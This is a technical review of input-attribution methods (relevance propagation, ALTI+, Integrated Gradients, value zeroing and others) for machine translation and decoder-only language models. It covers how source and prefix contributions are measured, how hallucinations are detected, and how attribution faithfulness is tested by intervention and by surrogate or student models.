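Voita and colleagues trained English–French models on 1 to 30 million sentence pairs and averaged the shares over 1,000 test pairs that all had the same source length and the same target length, for example 20 and 23 tokens. The source share declined as the translation progressed and dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence token. The growing number of prefix tokens does not by itself explain this decline, because the method divides relevance between the cross-attention output and the decoder's own vector before it divides the latter's share among the prefix tokens.

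The source share was higher when the model continued its own translation than when it continued a human one. Voita and colleagues suggest that the model's translations are simpler and use fewer rare words. When they replaced the prefix with part of an unrelated sentence, the source share fell substantially at every position, even when the false prefix was only one token long. Models trained on more data generally relied more on the source and concentrated on fewer source tokens.

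During training, the source share fell, then rose, and then changed little. After about 20,000 batches, the distribution of relevance over tokens was already close to its final form.

Voita and colleagues replaced 10 per cent of the tokens on either the source or the target side with random words during training, which should make a model rely less on that side. When given an unrelated target prefix at test time, the model trained on noisy targets had a higher source share than the ordinary model, and the one trained on noisy sources had a lower share. The shares measured by relevance propagation therefore changed in the expected direction. This result is stronger evidence for comparing models than for treating a share such as 0.7 as the true proportion for one word.

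### ALTI+

ALTI+, the method of Ferrando and colleagues, divides vectors instead of individual neurons. The output v of an attention block is, apart from a constant, a sum of transformed input vectors Tⱼ. The method scores each one by its closeness to the output, using the L1 norm:

cⱼ = max(0, ‖v‖₁ − ‖v − Tⱼ‖₁) / Σₖ max(0, ‖v‖₁ − ‖v − Tₖ‖₁)

For instance, if v = (3, 1) is the sum of (2, 1) and (1, 0), the distances are 1 and 3. Subtracting them from ‖v‖₁ = 4 leaves 3 and 1, so the shares are 75 and 25 per cent. If v is instead the sum of (4, 1) and (−1, 0), the second vector's share is zero. Like the relevance rule of Voita and colleagues, the formula assigns zero to an input whose contribution opposes the result.

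In cross-attention, the contributions of the encoder outputs and the residual connection sum to 1. ALTI+ divides the residual's share among the prefix positions according to their contributions in self-attention. It counts source information that entered an earlier prefix position in a lower layer towards the source. But like relevance propagation, it treats the prefix words themselves as given.

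ALTI+ multiplies shares from layer to layer, so the final balance is sensitive to the share in each layer. Suppose the residual connection receives the same share at every position in all six layers. If that share is 0.9, the prefix's final share is 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent, but if it is 0.7, the final share is only 12 per cent. A moderate error repeated in every layer could therefore change which input appears dominant.

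ALTI+ makes several approximations. It stops before the final softmax, omits the feed-forward blocks, and treats the attention weights as fixed, although the prefix determines the queries that produce them. It therefore gives a prefix word no credit for directing attention to the right German word.

Ferrando and colleagues applied the method to encoders and found that the input token contributed 41 per cent of the final encoder vector at its own position in their German–English model, and more than 47 per cent in M2M-100. More than half of each vector came from other positions, which is a reason to trace contributions all the way back to the source tokens.

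In M2M-100, the source share was markedly lower for translation from English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish. Translation from Zulu or Xhosa into English showed no such drop. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the model may treat a prefix in a language with little training data much like a corrupted prefix, and they call for further research.

ALTI+ and relevance propagation give conflicting results for the source's end-of-sentence token. Voita and colleagues found that their model used it much more than any other source token, whereas Ferrando and colleagues found that it contributed almost nothing to the cross-attention output. The two studies used different models and languages, but the methods could also explain the conflict. Relevance propagation sends relevance back through the softmax, so a token can receive relevance for attracting attention. ALTI+ counts only the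 vector that the token supplies, which is close to zero here. Both methods give shares that sum to one, but the shares can differ because they measure different things.

### Source share as a sign of hallucination

A translation unrelated to the source should have a low source share. Ferrando and colleagues tested this by inserting an unknown-word token into the prefix and selecting the cases where a reasonable translation turned into an unrelated one. The source share fell sharply in those cases. However, corrupting the prefix may affect the shares in ways that do not occur in ordinary hallucinations.

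Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, tested ALTI+ on hallucinations that arose without interference. They used 3,415 German–English translations that Guerreiro and colleagues had collected. Ten automatic criteria had flagged these 3,415, out of 1.8 million, as suspicious, and professional annotators judged 323 of them to be hallucinations. For each translation, Dale and colleagues averaged the source share over all output tokens.

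They compared this average with the model's log-probability per token and with LaBSE, a separate model that compares the meanings of sentences across languages. The table gives two measures in per cent. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random translation that isn't one, so guessing would score 50. Precision is the proportion of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the threshold is set to catch 90 per cent of all hallucinations.

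| Detector | AUC, all hallucinations | Precision, all | AUC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 83.0 | 13.9 | 93.5 | 31.0 |
| Source share (ALTI+) | 84.9 | 12.5 | 98.7 | 67.4 |
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 25.9 | 98.5 | 70.3 |

The source share was more than twice as precise as log-probability, and nearly as good as LaBSE, at detecting fully detached translations, in which none of the content has support in the source. For all hallucinations together, its precision was 12.5 per cent, only slightly above the 9.5 per cent that flagging every translation would give. Dale and colleagues attribute the difference to averaging, since a few invented words have little effect on the mean for a long sentence. Less severe errors had source shares similar to those of correct translations, which is unsurprising because a model can rely heavily on a German word and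 still mistranslate it.

Dale and colleagues also used the source share to choose replacement translations. They generated candidates by running the model with random parts switched off and picked the one with the highest share. In a manual evaluation of 200 sentences, this raised the proportion of correct translations from 20 to 49 per cent. Selecting by LaBSE score instead raised it to 56 per cent. The manual evaluation did not include a randomly chosen candidate, so it doesn't separate the benefit of using the source share from that of generating a new translation.

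Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, where they applied relevance propagation to English–Chinese translation. They provoked hallucinations by misspelling words, capitalising them or inserting a token at the start of the source, which gave 2,200 pairs, each containing an ordinary translation and a hallucination. The source share was about 0.1 higher in the hallucinations, on a scale from 0 to 1.

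This result may be compatible with the one from Dale and colleagues. Xu and colleagues altered the source, and if a misspelling makes the model produce an unrelated sentence, the source has strongly influenced the output. A source share measures how much the model depends on the source, not whether it uses the source correctly. The two studies also differ in attribution method, language pair and type of hallucination. Applying both methods to the same translations would show how much of the disagreement comes from the methods.

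Xu and colleagues found a clearer sign of hallucination in how the source contributions changed from one output word to the next. In a normal translation, the important source words shifted as the translation progressed. In a hallucination, the model kept relying on mostly the same source tokens, often near the start of the sentence. To measure this, they averaged the contributions over short stretches of output and computed the cosine similarity between neighbouring stretches.

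They then trained a small classifier on this similarity and on the contributions of the first and last source tokens. On naturally occurring hallucinations, it achieved an AUC of 91.4 per cent for German–English and 96.5 for English–Chinese. Removing the similarity features lowered these figures to 76.6 and 80.0, while removing the contributions of individual positions gave 92.7 and 96.1, so most of the information came from the pattern over time. A classifier using the same features computed from attention weights reached only 70.1 and 68.6.

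Detection was easier on the test sets than it would be in practice, because hallucinations made up 45 per cent of the German–English examples and 27 per cent of the English–Chinese ones. In a trial on 10,000 ordinary news sentences, 45 per cent of the 20 translations the classifier rated most suspicious were hallucinations. That is a useful rate for such a rare error, though most of the warnings were false.

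### The self-attribution fallacy

Decoder-only models face the same question of balance, between the prompt and the text they have already generated. Nguyen measured the balance on OLMoE-1B-7B with Integrated Gradients, using the same 120 short-answer questions as in the comparison of output scores. The absolute scores were distributed as follows:

| Part of the input | Share of absolute attribution |
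|---|---|
| Tokens the model had already generated | 29% |
| The question | 25% |
| System prompt (general instructions) | 10% |
| Chat-template tokens (formatting markers) | 36% |

Much of the template's share went to the beginning-of-sequence token, which Nguyen describes as an attention sink, a token that absorbs attention without carrying content. Excluding the template raises the generated tokens' share from 29 to 45 per cent, so even this simple comparison depends on which tokens are included.

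The percentages describe how one method distributes its scores and are not shares of the change in the logit. Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling, and on this model even the signed scores do not add up to the change. The answers were at most 16 tokens long, and longer outputs could give a different balance.

Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating scores on a model's own generated tokens as an answer to a question about the prompt. For example, when a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the prefix "Le chien est" helps to predict "noir", so a high score for the prefix can be correct. But a user who wants to know which English word "noir" comes from needs a score for "black", and the high prefix score does not show that "black" was unimportant.

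Suppose a summary contains an invented fact, and most of the attribution falls on the words just before it. A misleading passage in the source document could have led the model to write those words. An engineer who concludes from the attribution that the document played no part could make the wrong repair by trying to fix how the model generates text.

To measure attribution to the prompt alone, Nguyen kept the generated tokens at their real embeddings throughout the Integrated Gradients path. This reordered the prompt tokens. The rankings before and after the change had a correlation of only 0.63, and their top-five lists overlapped by 56 per cent on average. Deleting the prefix columns from an existing table would have left the order of the prompt tokens unchanged, so the analyst has to decide before computing the scores whether the prefix can receive attribution.

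Holding the prefix fixed still leaves out the prompt's influence on the earlier words. Nguyen instead explains a whole span of output by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens and scoring only the prompt. For an encoder-decoder model, this credits the source for each word at the step where the model produced it.

Suppose that blanking the German source lowers the probability of "ladies" from 0.8 to 0.01, leaves "and" unchanged, and lowers "gentlemen" after "ladies and" from 0.95 to 0.90. The source then makes the whole phrase about 84 times as probable, almost entirely because of its effect on "ladies", even though it seems almost irrelevant when the last step is measured alone.

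## Tests by intervention

Attribution scores imply something about how a model would respond to a different input, and an analyst can test this by changing the input and running the model again. The usual test changes the highest-scoring tokens, for example the top five, and measures how far the probability of the original output word or the quality of the whole translation falls. Changing any five tokens of a short sentence does some damage, so the analyst repeats the test with five random tokens and with the five that a rival method ranks highest. If the ranking is good, changing its top five tokens should cause the largest fall.

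### Deleting, masking and replacing words

Suppose "Dank" ("thanks") has the highest score in "Zunächst herzlichen Dank, Herr Burtone, für Ihren Bericht". Deleting it makes the sentence ungrammatical and moves every later word forward one position. Masking it by replacing its embedding with zeros keeps the later words in place, but introduces a vector that never occurred in training. Replacing it with another noun, such as "Tisch" ("table"), uses only embeddings the model was trained on and keeps the sentence grammatical, but turns it into nonsense. The translation may then get worse partly because it mentions a table, not only because it no longer mentions thanks.

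A large fall in the model's score after a token is deleted may reflect the strangeness of the new input rather than the loss of information. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) describe the objection that, when whole tokens are removed, predictions on the corrupted inputs may not show how the model processed the original sentence. Comparing the result with random deletions only partly controls for this. Deleting "liebe" from "liebe Kolleginnen und Kollegen" leaves a normal phrase, but deleting a main verb usually breaks the sentence. A ranking that favours grammatically essential words may therefore do well partly because it produces stranger inputs.

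### Source words in translation models

He, Tu and colleagues (2019) tried all three operations on encoder-decoder translation models in an early study, *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*. For each output word, they computed Integrated Gradients of its probability, holding the target prefix fixed and using 300 points on the line from all-zero source embeddings to the actual embeddings. They then summed each source word's scores over the whole translation to get a single score per word.

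Most of the tests used Transformers, trained on 20.6 million sentence pairs for Chinese and English, 35.5 million for English and French, and 1.9 million for English and Japanese. He and colleagues also tested RNN-Search, an older recurrent encoder-decoder model with attention, on Chinese to English. They compared Integrated Gradients with four other ways of choosing words:

- at random;
- at random among content words, meaning nouns, verbs and adjectives;
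- by frequency in the training data, leaving out the 50 most common words;
- by cross-attention in the last layer.

They measured the damage in BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one. In Chinese-to-English translation, changing the five words that Integrated Gradients ranked highest lowered the Transformer's BLEU by over 4 points more than changing random words, and by about 1 point more than changing the words that attention ranked highest. Changing content words or frequent words did only slightly more damage than changing random ones. Changing the words Integrated Gradients chose did the most damage under all three operations, although deletion lowered BLEU the most overall and replacement the least.

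Masking five words reduced BLEU by 55 per cent on the Transformer and 64 per cent on RNN-Search. Integrated Gradients also ranked first, and random choice last, in the other five translation directions.

The advantage over random choice is real but smaller than the total drop suggests. On a sample of 500 sentences, the Chinese–English Transformer had a BLEU of 23.57. If that score is typical, masking the top five words lowered BLEU by about 13 points and masking five random words would have lowered it by up to 9, so most of the drop comes from the number of words masked.

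BLEU is also more sensitive to the masking of Chinese words that correspond to two or more English words, because masking one can remove several words from the translation. These words made up 8.7 per cent of the source but received 14.6 per cent of the importance. The attribution scores did identify these words, but the result concerns influence on a whole translation, so it is weak evidence that the scores for any single output word are right.

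The scores and the test also measure slightly different things. Integrated Gradients kept the prefix fixed, while the test let the model translate the altered sentence from scratch, so an early change in the translation could affect everything after it. The ranking still predicted the damage, which is some evidence that a word's direct influence is a useful guide to its total influence.

He and colleagues also tried a more direct method, masking each source word in turn and recording the change in BLEU. When the test masked one word, this erasure ranking damaged translation more than Integrated Gradients did, as expected, because erasure had already measured nearly the same thing. Integrated Gradients did more damage when the test masked two or more words. The toy model in which either feature suffices shows how this can happen. Erasure would rank both features the same as features that have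 no effect, while Integrated Gradients would rank them higher.

Ten annotators checked the 500 sentences for Chinese words that the Transformer had failed to translate, and found 553 in 178 of the sentences. Untranslated words should contribute little to the output and so have low scores, so He and colleagues compared them with the words each method ranked lowest. For the lowest 15 per cent, the F1 score was 0.34 for Integrated Gradients, 0.19 for erasure and 0.12 for attention. A low Integrated Gradients score is therefore a better sign of an omission than low attention, but it is still far from reliable.

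These results come from 2019 models and are now dated. They also don't cover the plain gradient or the prefix. Integrated Gradients beat random scores less consistently in Huang and Chan's tests on two decoder-only models.

### Swapping words that should not matter

In 2021, Ding and Koehn reversed the logic of the deletion test by swapping nouns such as "grandmother" and "aunt", which should leave both the model's decision and the attribution unchanged.

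The Winobias sentences were one of four datasets. Two others test whether a verb is singular or plural: Syneval, which consists of constructed sentences such as "the consultant that loves the parents", and news sentences from the Penn Treebank. The fourth, CoNLL, tests the gender of a pronoun after several hundred words of context. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the highest-scoring noun matched the model's prediction.

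| Model and dataset | Ordinary gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Penn Treebank | 45.2 | 78.0 | 81.6 |
| LSTM, Syneval | 30.4 | 95.0 | 88.8 |
| LSTM, CoNLL | 28.8 | 79.9 | 58.5 |
| QRNN, Penn Treebank | 46.3 | 57.5 | 69.7 |
| QRNN, Syneval | 51.1 | 70.7 | 79.7 |
| QRNN, CoNLL | 66.9 | 50.3 | 73.7 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 55.1 | 84.2 | 73.4 |
| Transformer, Syneval | 72.3 | 89.5 | 84.9 |
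| Transformer, CoNLL | 67.4 | 95.6 | 82.9 |

On these three datasets, Integrated Gradients did best for the QRNN and SmoothGrad did best for the Transformer. The same pattern held for the swaps on Syneval. When the model chose the right verb form, SmoothGrad gave the highest correlation between the scores before and after a swap for the Transformer (0.60), and Integrated Gradients gave the highest for the LSTM (0.74) and the QRNN (0.45).

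Small changes to a model also altered the results. Ding and Koehn trained a three-layer QRNN to imitate the four-layer one. With Integrated Gradients, the share of matching nouns on Syneval rose from 80 to 98 per cent, and the correlation under swaps rose from 0.45 to 0.73. When they varied the depth, width and number of heads of small Transformers, they found only noisy trends that depended on the attribution method. They concluded that researchers should test a method on the exact model they want to explain.

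These tests never measure how much a word affects the prediction. In one example, a small Transformer correctly predicted a singular verb after "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery". All three methods gave the highest score to "recovery", although the subject is "fact". The noun test counts this as a success because "recovery" is also singular. Replacing "recovery" with "recoveries" and running the model again would show whether the model relied on the wrong noun.

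Later work supports the warning about generalising between models more than it supports any one method. Huang and Chan, for example, found that the methods ranked differently on Llama and Mistral, two decoder-only language models of similar size.

### One example and many

*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) compared gradients with the effect of a large change more directly. It studied attention heads using words whose translation depends on an earlier sentence. English "it", for instance, becomes "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the gender of the noun it refers to. The model passes the test if it gives the correct translation a higher probability than versions with the wrong word.

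Maka and colleagues forced one head to put 99 per cent of its attention on a chosen token, such as the noun that "it" refers to. They measured how this changed the model's accuracy, then asked whether gradients could have predicted the change. They took the gradient with respect to the head's attention weight, not the input embeddings, and the models they used (EuroLLM, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3) are all decoder-only. The results therefore do not directly concern input tokens or encoder-decoder models.

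Maka and colleagues computed the gradient from the probability of the best wrong word minus that of the right word, counting only examples where the model was wrong. They averaged it over the whole dataset, which had 12,000 examples for German pronouns. The table gives the correlation between this average and the change in accuracy across combinations of a head and a pair of token positions. Average precision is 1 if all the combinations that clearly improve accuracy rank first.

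| Model and test | Correlation, all combinations | Correlation where accuracy rose | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 1.7B, German pronouns, five context sentences | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B, German pronouns, one context sentence | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| EuroLLM 9B, German pronouns | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, German pronouns | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, French pronouns | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
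| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, German omitted verbs | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 1B, German pronouns | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

Average precision is a better guide to practical value than the correlations in the second column. Those correlations are high, but an analyst can't use them to make predictions, because only testing shows which combinations raise accuracy. Average precision depended heavily on the choice of output score. When the score was the log-probability of the right word alone, average precision was 0.04 or less in six of the seven settings, which supports the earlier case for contrasts between two words.

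Maka and colleagues explain the weak correlation for falls in accuracy by what the intervention takes away. Attention weights must add up to one, so raising one weight lowers the others. Write a for the original weight on the chosen token, C for the new weight, and g for the gradient of the right word's advantage with respect to that weight. If the other weights shrink in proportion, the full first-order prediction is

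change ≈ (C − a)(g − ḡ)

where ḡ is the average gradient for the other tokens, weighted by the attention they originally received. The ranking uses g and leaves out ḡ. If the head was already reading something more useful, ḡ is larger than g, and the intervention does harm even when g is positive. Part of the error therefore comes from describing the change incompletely, and would remain if the model were exactly linear.

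Non-linearity also makes gradients less reliable. For three selected heads, Maka and colleagues moved the attention weight through 11 values from 0.01 to 0.99 and recomputed the gradient each time. In single examples, the gradient rose and fell and even changed sign, but the average over the dataset changed in only one direction. A single gradient can therefore give the wrong direction for the effect of a large change. The average is steadier because the fluctuations of different examples partly cancel.

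This average is taken over thousands of sentences, whereas SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients average over variations of one sentence's embeddings. It suits questions about accuracy on those sentences but cannot explain why a model wrote "er" in one particular translation.

Even with averaging, Maka and colleagues used gradients only to shortlist combinations, then ran the intervention on the top 3 per cent. For EuroLLM 9B, this cut the estimated computing time from 5,824 to 175 hours on one graphics processor. They also found heads that attended strongly to the relevant token but made no clear difference to accuracy at any attention weight, perhaps because other heads served the same function.

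### Removing parts singly and together

Redundant parts of a model can make a gradient ranking look wrong in one test and right in another. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small decoder-only Transformers to reverse or sort sequences of numbers. Each model had four layers and 20 components: 16 attention heads and four feed-forward blocks. Training used sequences of three to seven numbers, and the tests used eight to eleven.

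Ye scored each component by the size of the gradient with respect to its weights, then replaced the component's output with its average and measured the fall in accuracy. For reversal, the rankings by gradient size and by fall in accuracy had an average correlation of 0.72 over nine training runs. For sorting, the average over ten runs was 0.27, and individual runs ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Replacing the output with zeros gave similar averages, 0.73 and 0.34, so the choice of replacement does not explain the difference between the tasks.

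In the sorting models, heads in the second layer tended to have large gradients but little effect when removed alone. Heads in the last layer showed the opposite pattern. Removing one of the overrated components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye concludes that these components can replace one another.

Ye reports the joint fall as 14 times what the single removals predict, but this compares removing several components with removing one. The sum of the single falls is a fairer prediction. Runs had 3.5 overrated heads on average. If each joint test removed that many components, the single falls would add up to about 11 points, and the joint fall would be about four times as large. That is still strong evidence of redundancy, though the difference varied between runs. In one run, single removals caused a fall of 9 points and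 the joint removal caused a fall of only 14.

The joint result also weakens the claim that the gradient ranking was wrong. In another test on the sorting models, Ye removed the two most overrated components of each model and, separately, the two most underrated. Accuracy fell by 25 points without the overrated pair and by 14 without the underrated pair, with large variation between runs. The components with large gradients therefore mattered as a group, although removing them one at a time did not show this. In the reversal models, removing the underrated pair lowered accuracy more (36 points against 10), so the gradient ranking did miss important components there.

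The error was the opposite in the either-suffices toy model, where gradient × input gave redundant features a score of zero. The errors differ because Ye measured the norm of a gradient with respect to weights, and a component's weights can affect the loss in many directions even when the model could do without the component. Redundancy can therefore make a gradient score too low or too high, depending on which score is used and whether the test removes one part or several.

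This experiment used tiny models, artificial tasks and sequences longer than those in training, so it was far from a test of input attribution in translation. But it shows that gradients can be useful even when they disagree with single removals.

### How much information a test removes

Some tests don't require a fixed number of tokens to be chosen. Zhao and Shan introduced two such tests in 2024, both of which use each token's score sᵢ, between 0 and 1, as a probability. The sufficiency test keeps each token's embedding with probability sᵢ and otherwise sets it to zero, then measures how closely the model's output distribution matches the original. The comprehensiveness test keeps each embedding with probability 1 − sᵢ and measures how much the distribution changes. Zhao and Shan intended these soft perturbations to produce less unnatural inputs than removing all the top tokens at once.

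Huang and Chan found that the measures favour methods with larger average scores. The expected share of tokens that the sufficiency test keeps is

π̂ = (s₁ + … + s_m) / m

for an input of m tokens. Suppose one method scores four words 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. The rankings are identical, but the first method keeps 0.8 words on average and the second keeps 1.6. The second will usually do better on sufficiency because the model sees more of the sentence. It will usually do better on comprehensiveness too, because that test removes more.

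Film reviews from the IMDb dataset, classified by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, show the effect on sufficiency. Higher scores are supposed to mean better attribution.

| Scoring method | Original sufficiency score | Expected words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.132 | 80 |
| Ordinary gradient | 0.087 | 21 |
| Gradient × input | 0.086 | 19 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.089 | 18 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.138 | 62 |

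Random scores beat all three established gradient methods because the random scores kept about four times as many words. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, also kept many words. The same problem may affect other published comparisons. Noiser had its large lead over gradient methods on a measure that also zeroes parts of the embeddings according to the scores, so some of that lead could come from higher average scores.

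To correct the measures, Huang and Chan raise every score to a power α, chosen so that the average becomes a fixed target π:

(s₁^α + … + s_m^α) / m = π

The test is repeated for targets from 0.05 to 0.95, and the results are summarised by the area under the curve. All methods keep the same expected number of tokens at each target.

The correction does not remove every effect of scale. With a target of 0.5, the scores in the four-word example become about 0.69, 0.52, 0.39 and 0.39 for the first method and 0.85, 0.52, 0.31 and 0.31 for the second. Both methods now keep two words on average and still rank the words the same way, but the second keeps its top word more often. Huang and Chan partly intend this, because they want scores to act as calibrated probabilities. However, the scale of gradient scores often depends on an arbitrary choice of normalisation.

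With the corrected measures, the averages over five datasets were:

| Scoring method | Llama, sufficiency | Llama, comprehensiveness | Mistral, sufficiency | Mistral, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |
| Ordinary gradient | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.490 |
| Gradient × input | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
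| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |

The gradient methods now beat random scores on sufficiency for both models, but on comprehensiveness only for Llama. Plain gradients did about as well as Integrated Gradients, so this test doesn't support the idea that averaging gradients along a line makes scores more faithful.

Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but its lead on Llama depended on one dataset, BoolQ, where every method scored above 1.5. Without BoolQ, its Llama average would be 0.55, slightly below raw attention's 0.57. Huang and Chan note that the methods generally beat random scores only when the target exceeded 0.5. It is unclear whether the models need a lot of context or the methods rank the wrong words highest.

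Tests on a model's components can have a similar flaw. Arora and colleagues examine a benchmark that keeps a growing share of components and measures the area under the resulting curve. Adding components in random order scores about 0.25, because the last step goes from half of the components to all of them, which restores the model's behaviour regardless of order. Their alternative measure spaces the shares logarithmically, which gives more weight to small sets of components.

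### When a local gradient predicts a large change

A local gradient predicts a large change well if the slope stays roughly constant up to the new input. None of these experiments tested whether this holds for plain input gradients in an encoder-decoder model. Maka and colleagues studied attention weights, Ye studied the weights of components, and He and colleagues averaged gradients along a line. The closest evidence is the earlier finding by Liu and colleagues that, in decoder-only models used for translation, zeroing the tokens with the highest gradient × input scores does more damage than zeroing random ones.

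The gradient's prediction is most credible when the output depends on a token that no other token can substitute for, and when the gradient keeps its sign between the original input and the new one. The analyst can check the sign with two or three extra backward passes between the two inputs. The gradient must also measure the effect of the same change that the test makes, since a score for scaling "Herr" towards zero may be a poor guide to the effect of swapping it for "Frau".

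Redundancy, as in the "gentlemen" example, makes the prediction fail even if every slope stays constant when inputs are removed one at a time. Saturation and rapid fluctuation also make it fail, and the single-example gradients of Maka and colleagues show that even the predicted direction can be wrong.

Direct intervention takes little compute for one prediction in an ordinary sentence. Masking each of 20 tokens takes 20 runs of the model, and masking every pair takes another 190. Gradients save much more time with thousands of attention heads or very long inputs, where they can produce a shortlist for intervention. A shortlist based on gradient × input can still leave out redundant tokens, so an analyst who suspects that the source and prefix carry the same information should mask them together, whatever their scores.

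## Tests by training a second model on the scores

If attribution scores capture how a translation model gets from its input to its output, a second model that receives those scores should reproduce the output more accurately. The second model trains on the scores or on the words they select. Unlike deletion tests, this method does not require the analyst to feed the original model damaged sentences. However, the second model may benefit from the scores for reasons unrelated to how the first one works.

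### Surrogates that see only the top words

Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, wanted a test that covers every output word, including those that annotators cannot align to any source word. Using forced decoding, they recorded the translation model's most probable word at each step. They then used an attribution method to score the source and prefix words for that prediction, and kept the k highest-scoring words from each side. They trained a new model, the surrogate, to predict the recorded word from the selected words alone.

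The result is the surrogate's perplexity on held-out sentences. With Q the probability that the surrogate gives the recorded word, averaged over N predictions,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σₙ log Qₙ)

A perplexity of 5 means that the surrogate typically gives the right word a probability of one in five, so lower is better. Li and colleagues trained three surrogates for each method (feed-forward, recurrent and self-attention) and used the best result, so that a method would not fail just because one design didn't suit it.

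They compared attention, the gradient norm, gradient × input and prediction difference, which replaces a word's embedding with zeros and records how far the probability falls. As a baseline, they also gave the selected words to the original translation model and masked the rest. One set of results for a Transformer was:

| Method | Perplexity, best surrogate | Perplexity, original model with other words masked |
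|---|---|---|
| Prediction difference | 5.5 | 54.3 |
| Gradient norm (L1) | 10.7 | 193.4 |
| Attention | 13.8 | 196.9 |
| Gradient × input | 119.5 | 13,400 |

The original model did far worse than the surrogates because it had learned to translate whole sentences. Li and colleagues therefore trust the masking results less, though the ranking is the same. They conclude that prediction difference is the best of the four methods and that the gradient norm is also good.

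The poor result for gradient × input matches what Ding and colleagues found with their Transformers, where the signed product gave much worse alignments than the mean absolute gradient. Selecting the highest signed scores discards every word with a large negative score. If the sign is close to random, that removes about half of the important words.

A method scores well on the surrogate test if it picks words that predict the output well, whether or not the original model relied on them. As in the alignment test, a method would therefore get credit for picking "Kollegen" even if the model produced "gentlemen" entirely from "ladies and". The test also takes k words each from the source and the prefix, so it cannot detect errors in how a method divides importance between the two.

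The attribution method selects words after the prediction is known, so the selection itself can reveal the prediction. A useless method that selected the first source word whenever the prediction was a noun, and the last one otherwise, would still give the second model information about the prediction. This problem is more serious when the second model receives a complete table of scores.

### Putting the scores into a student's attention

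Nourbakhsh and colleagues gave a second model (the student) the full source sentence and an attribution map, a matrix with one row per source token and one column per target token. The maps came from two pretrained encoder-decoder models (the teachers), Marian-MT (74 million parameters) and the multilingual mBART (610 million). The student had Marian-MT's architecture but started untrained. It learned from 220,000 sentence pairs each for German, French and Arabic into English.

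They used Inseq to compute maps with eight methods. Five assign scores at the input embeddings: the gradient norm, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal values on the actual input with those on a reference input and passes the differences back layer by layer. The sixth, gradient × activation, applies the gradient × input formula to a hidden layer, here the encoder's last. The seventh is attention, averaged over all layers and heads.

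The eighth was value zeroing, which Mohebbi and colleagues introduced in 2023. It sets the value vector of one token j to zero, keeps all queries and keys as they were, and recomputes the hidden vector at position i. With xᵢ the original vector and xᵢ⁻ʲ the recomputed one, the score is

Cᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(xᵢ⁻ʲ, xᵢ)

If zeroing changes the vector from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the score is 0.04. A token whose value vector is near zero gets a score near zero, even if it receives a lot of attention. This can happen with the end-of-sentence token.

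Nourbakhsh and colleagues rescaled each column of a map so that its lowest score became 0 and its highest 1. They then combined the map with the student's attention scores before the softmax, using one of four operators. Suppose the student's scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0.5, and the map's values are 0, 1 and 0.5. The resulting attention weights are:

| Operator | Scores before softmax | Attention weights |
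|---|---|---|
| No map | 2, 1, 0.5 | 0.63, 0.23, 0.14 |
| Add | 2, 2, 1 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 |
| Multiply | 0, 1, 0.25 | 0.20, 0.54, 0.26 |
| Average | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.38, 0.38, 0.23 |
| Replace | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 |

Multiplication worked best in almost every case. Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe it as a gate that suppresses tokens with attributions near zero, but this holds only for positive attention scores. Multiplying a score of −3 by zero raises it to 0 and gives the token more weight. Averaging was nearly always the weakest operator, probably because a student can learn to double its own scores, which makes averaging equivalent to adding half the map.

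### Which maps helped

The table gives the student's BLEU when Nourbakhsh and colleagues multiplied the maps into the encoder's self-attention. The student had to reproduce the human reference translation.

| Map | German, Marian-MT | German, mBART | French, Marian-MT | French, mBART | Arabic, Marian-MT | Arabic, mBART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 25.8 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 27.1 | 40.7 | 40.7 |
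| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 24.9 | 33.5 | 32.7 | 48.1 | 48.3 |
| Gradient × input | 33.7 | 28.2 | 37.6 | 37.5 | 54.1 | 53.7 |
| Gradient norm | 33.8 | 28.4 | 37.9 | 38.0 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 34.2 | 28.4 | 37.7 | 38.2 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 35.4 | 28.8 | 40.1 | 37.5 | 54.2 | 53.5 |
| Gradient × activation, last encoder layer | 37.7 | 32.2 | 42.1 | 42.9 | 57.5 | 59.5 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 39.0 | 55.8 | 59.7 | 66.4 | 73.4 |
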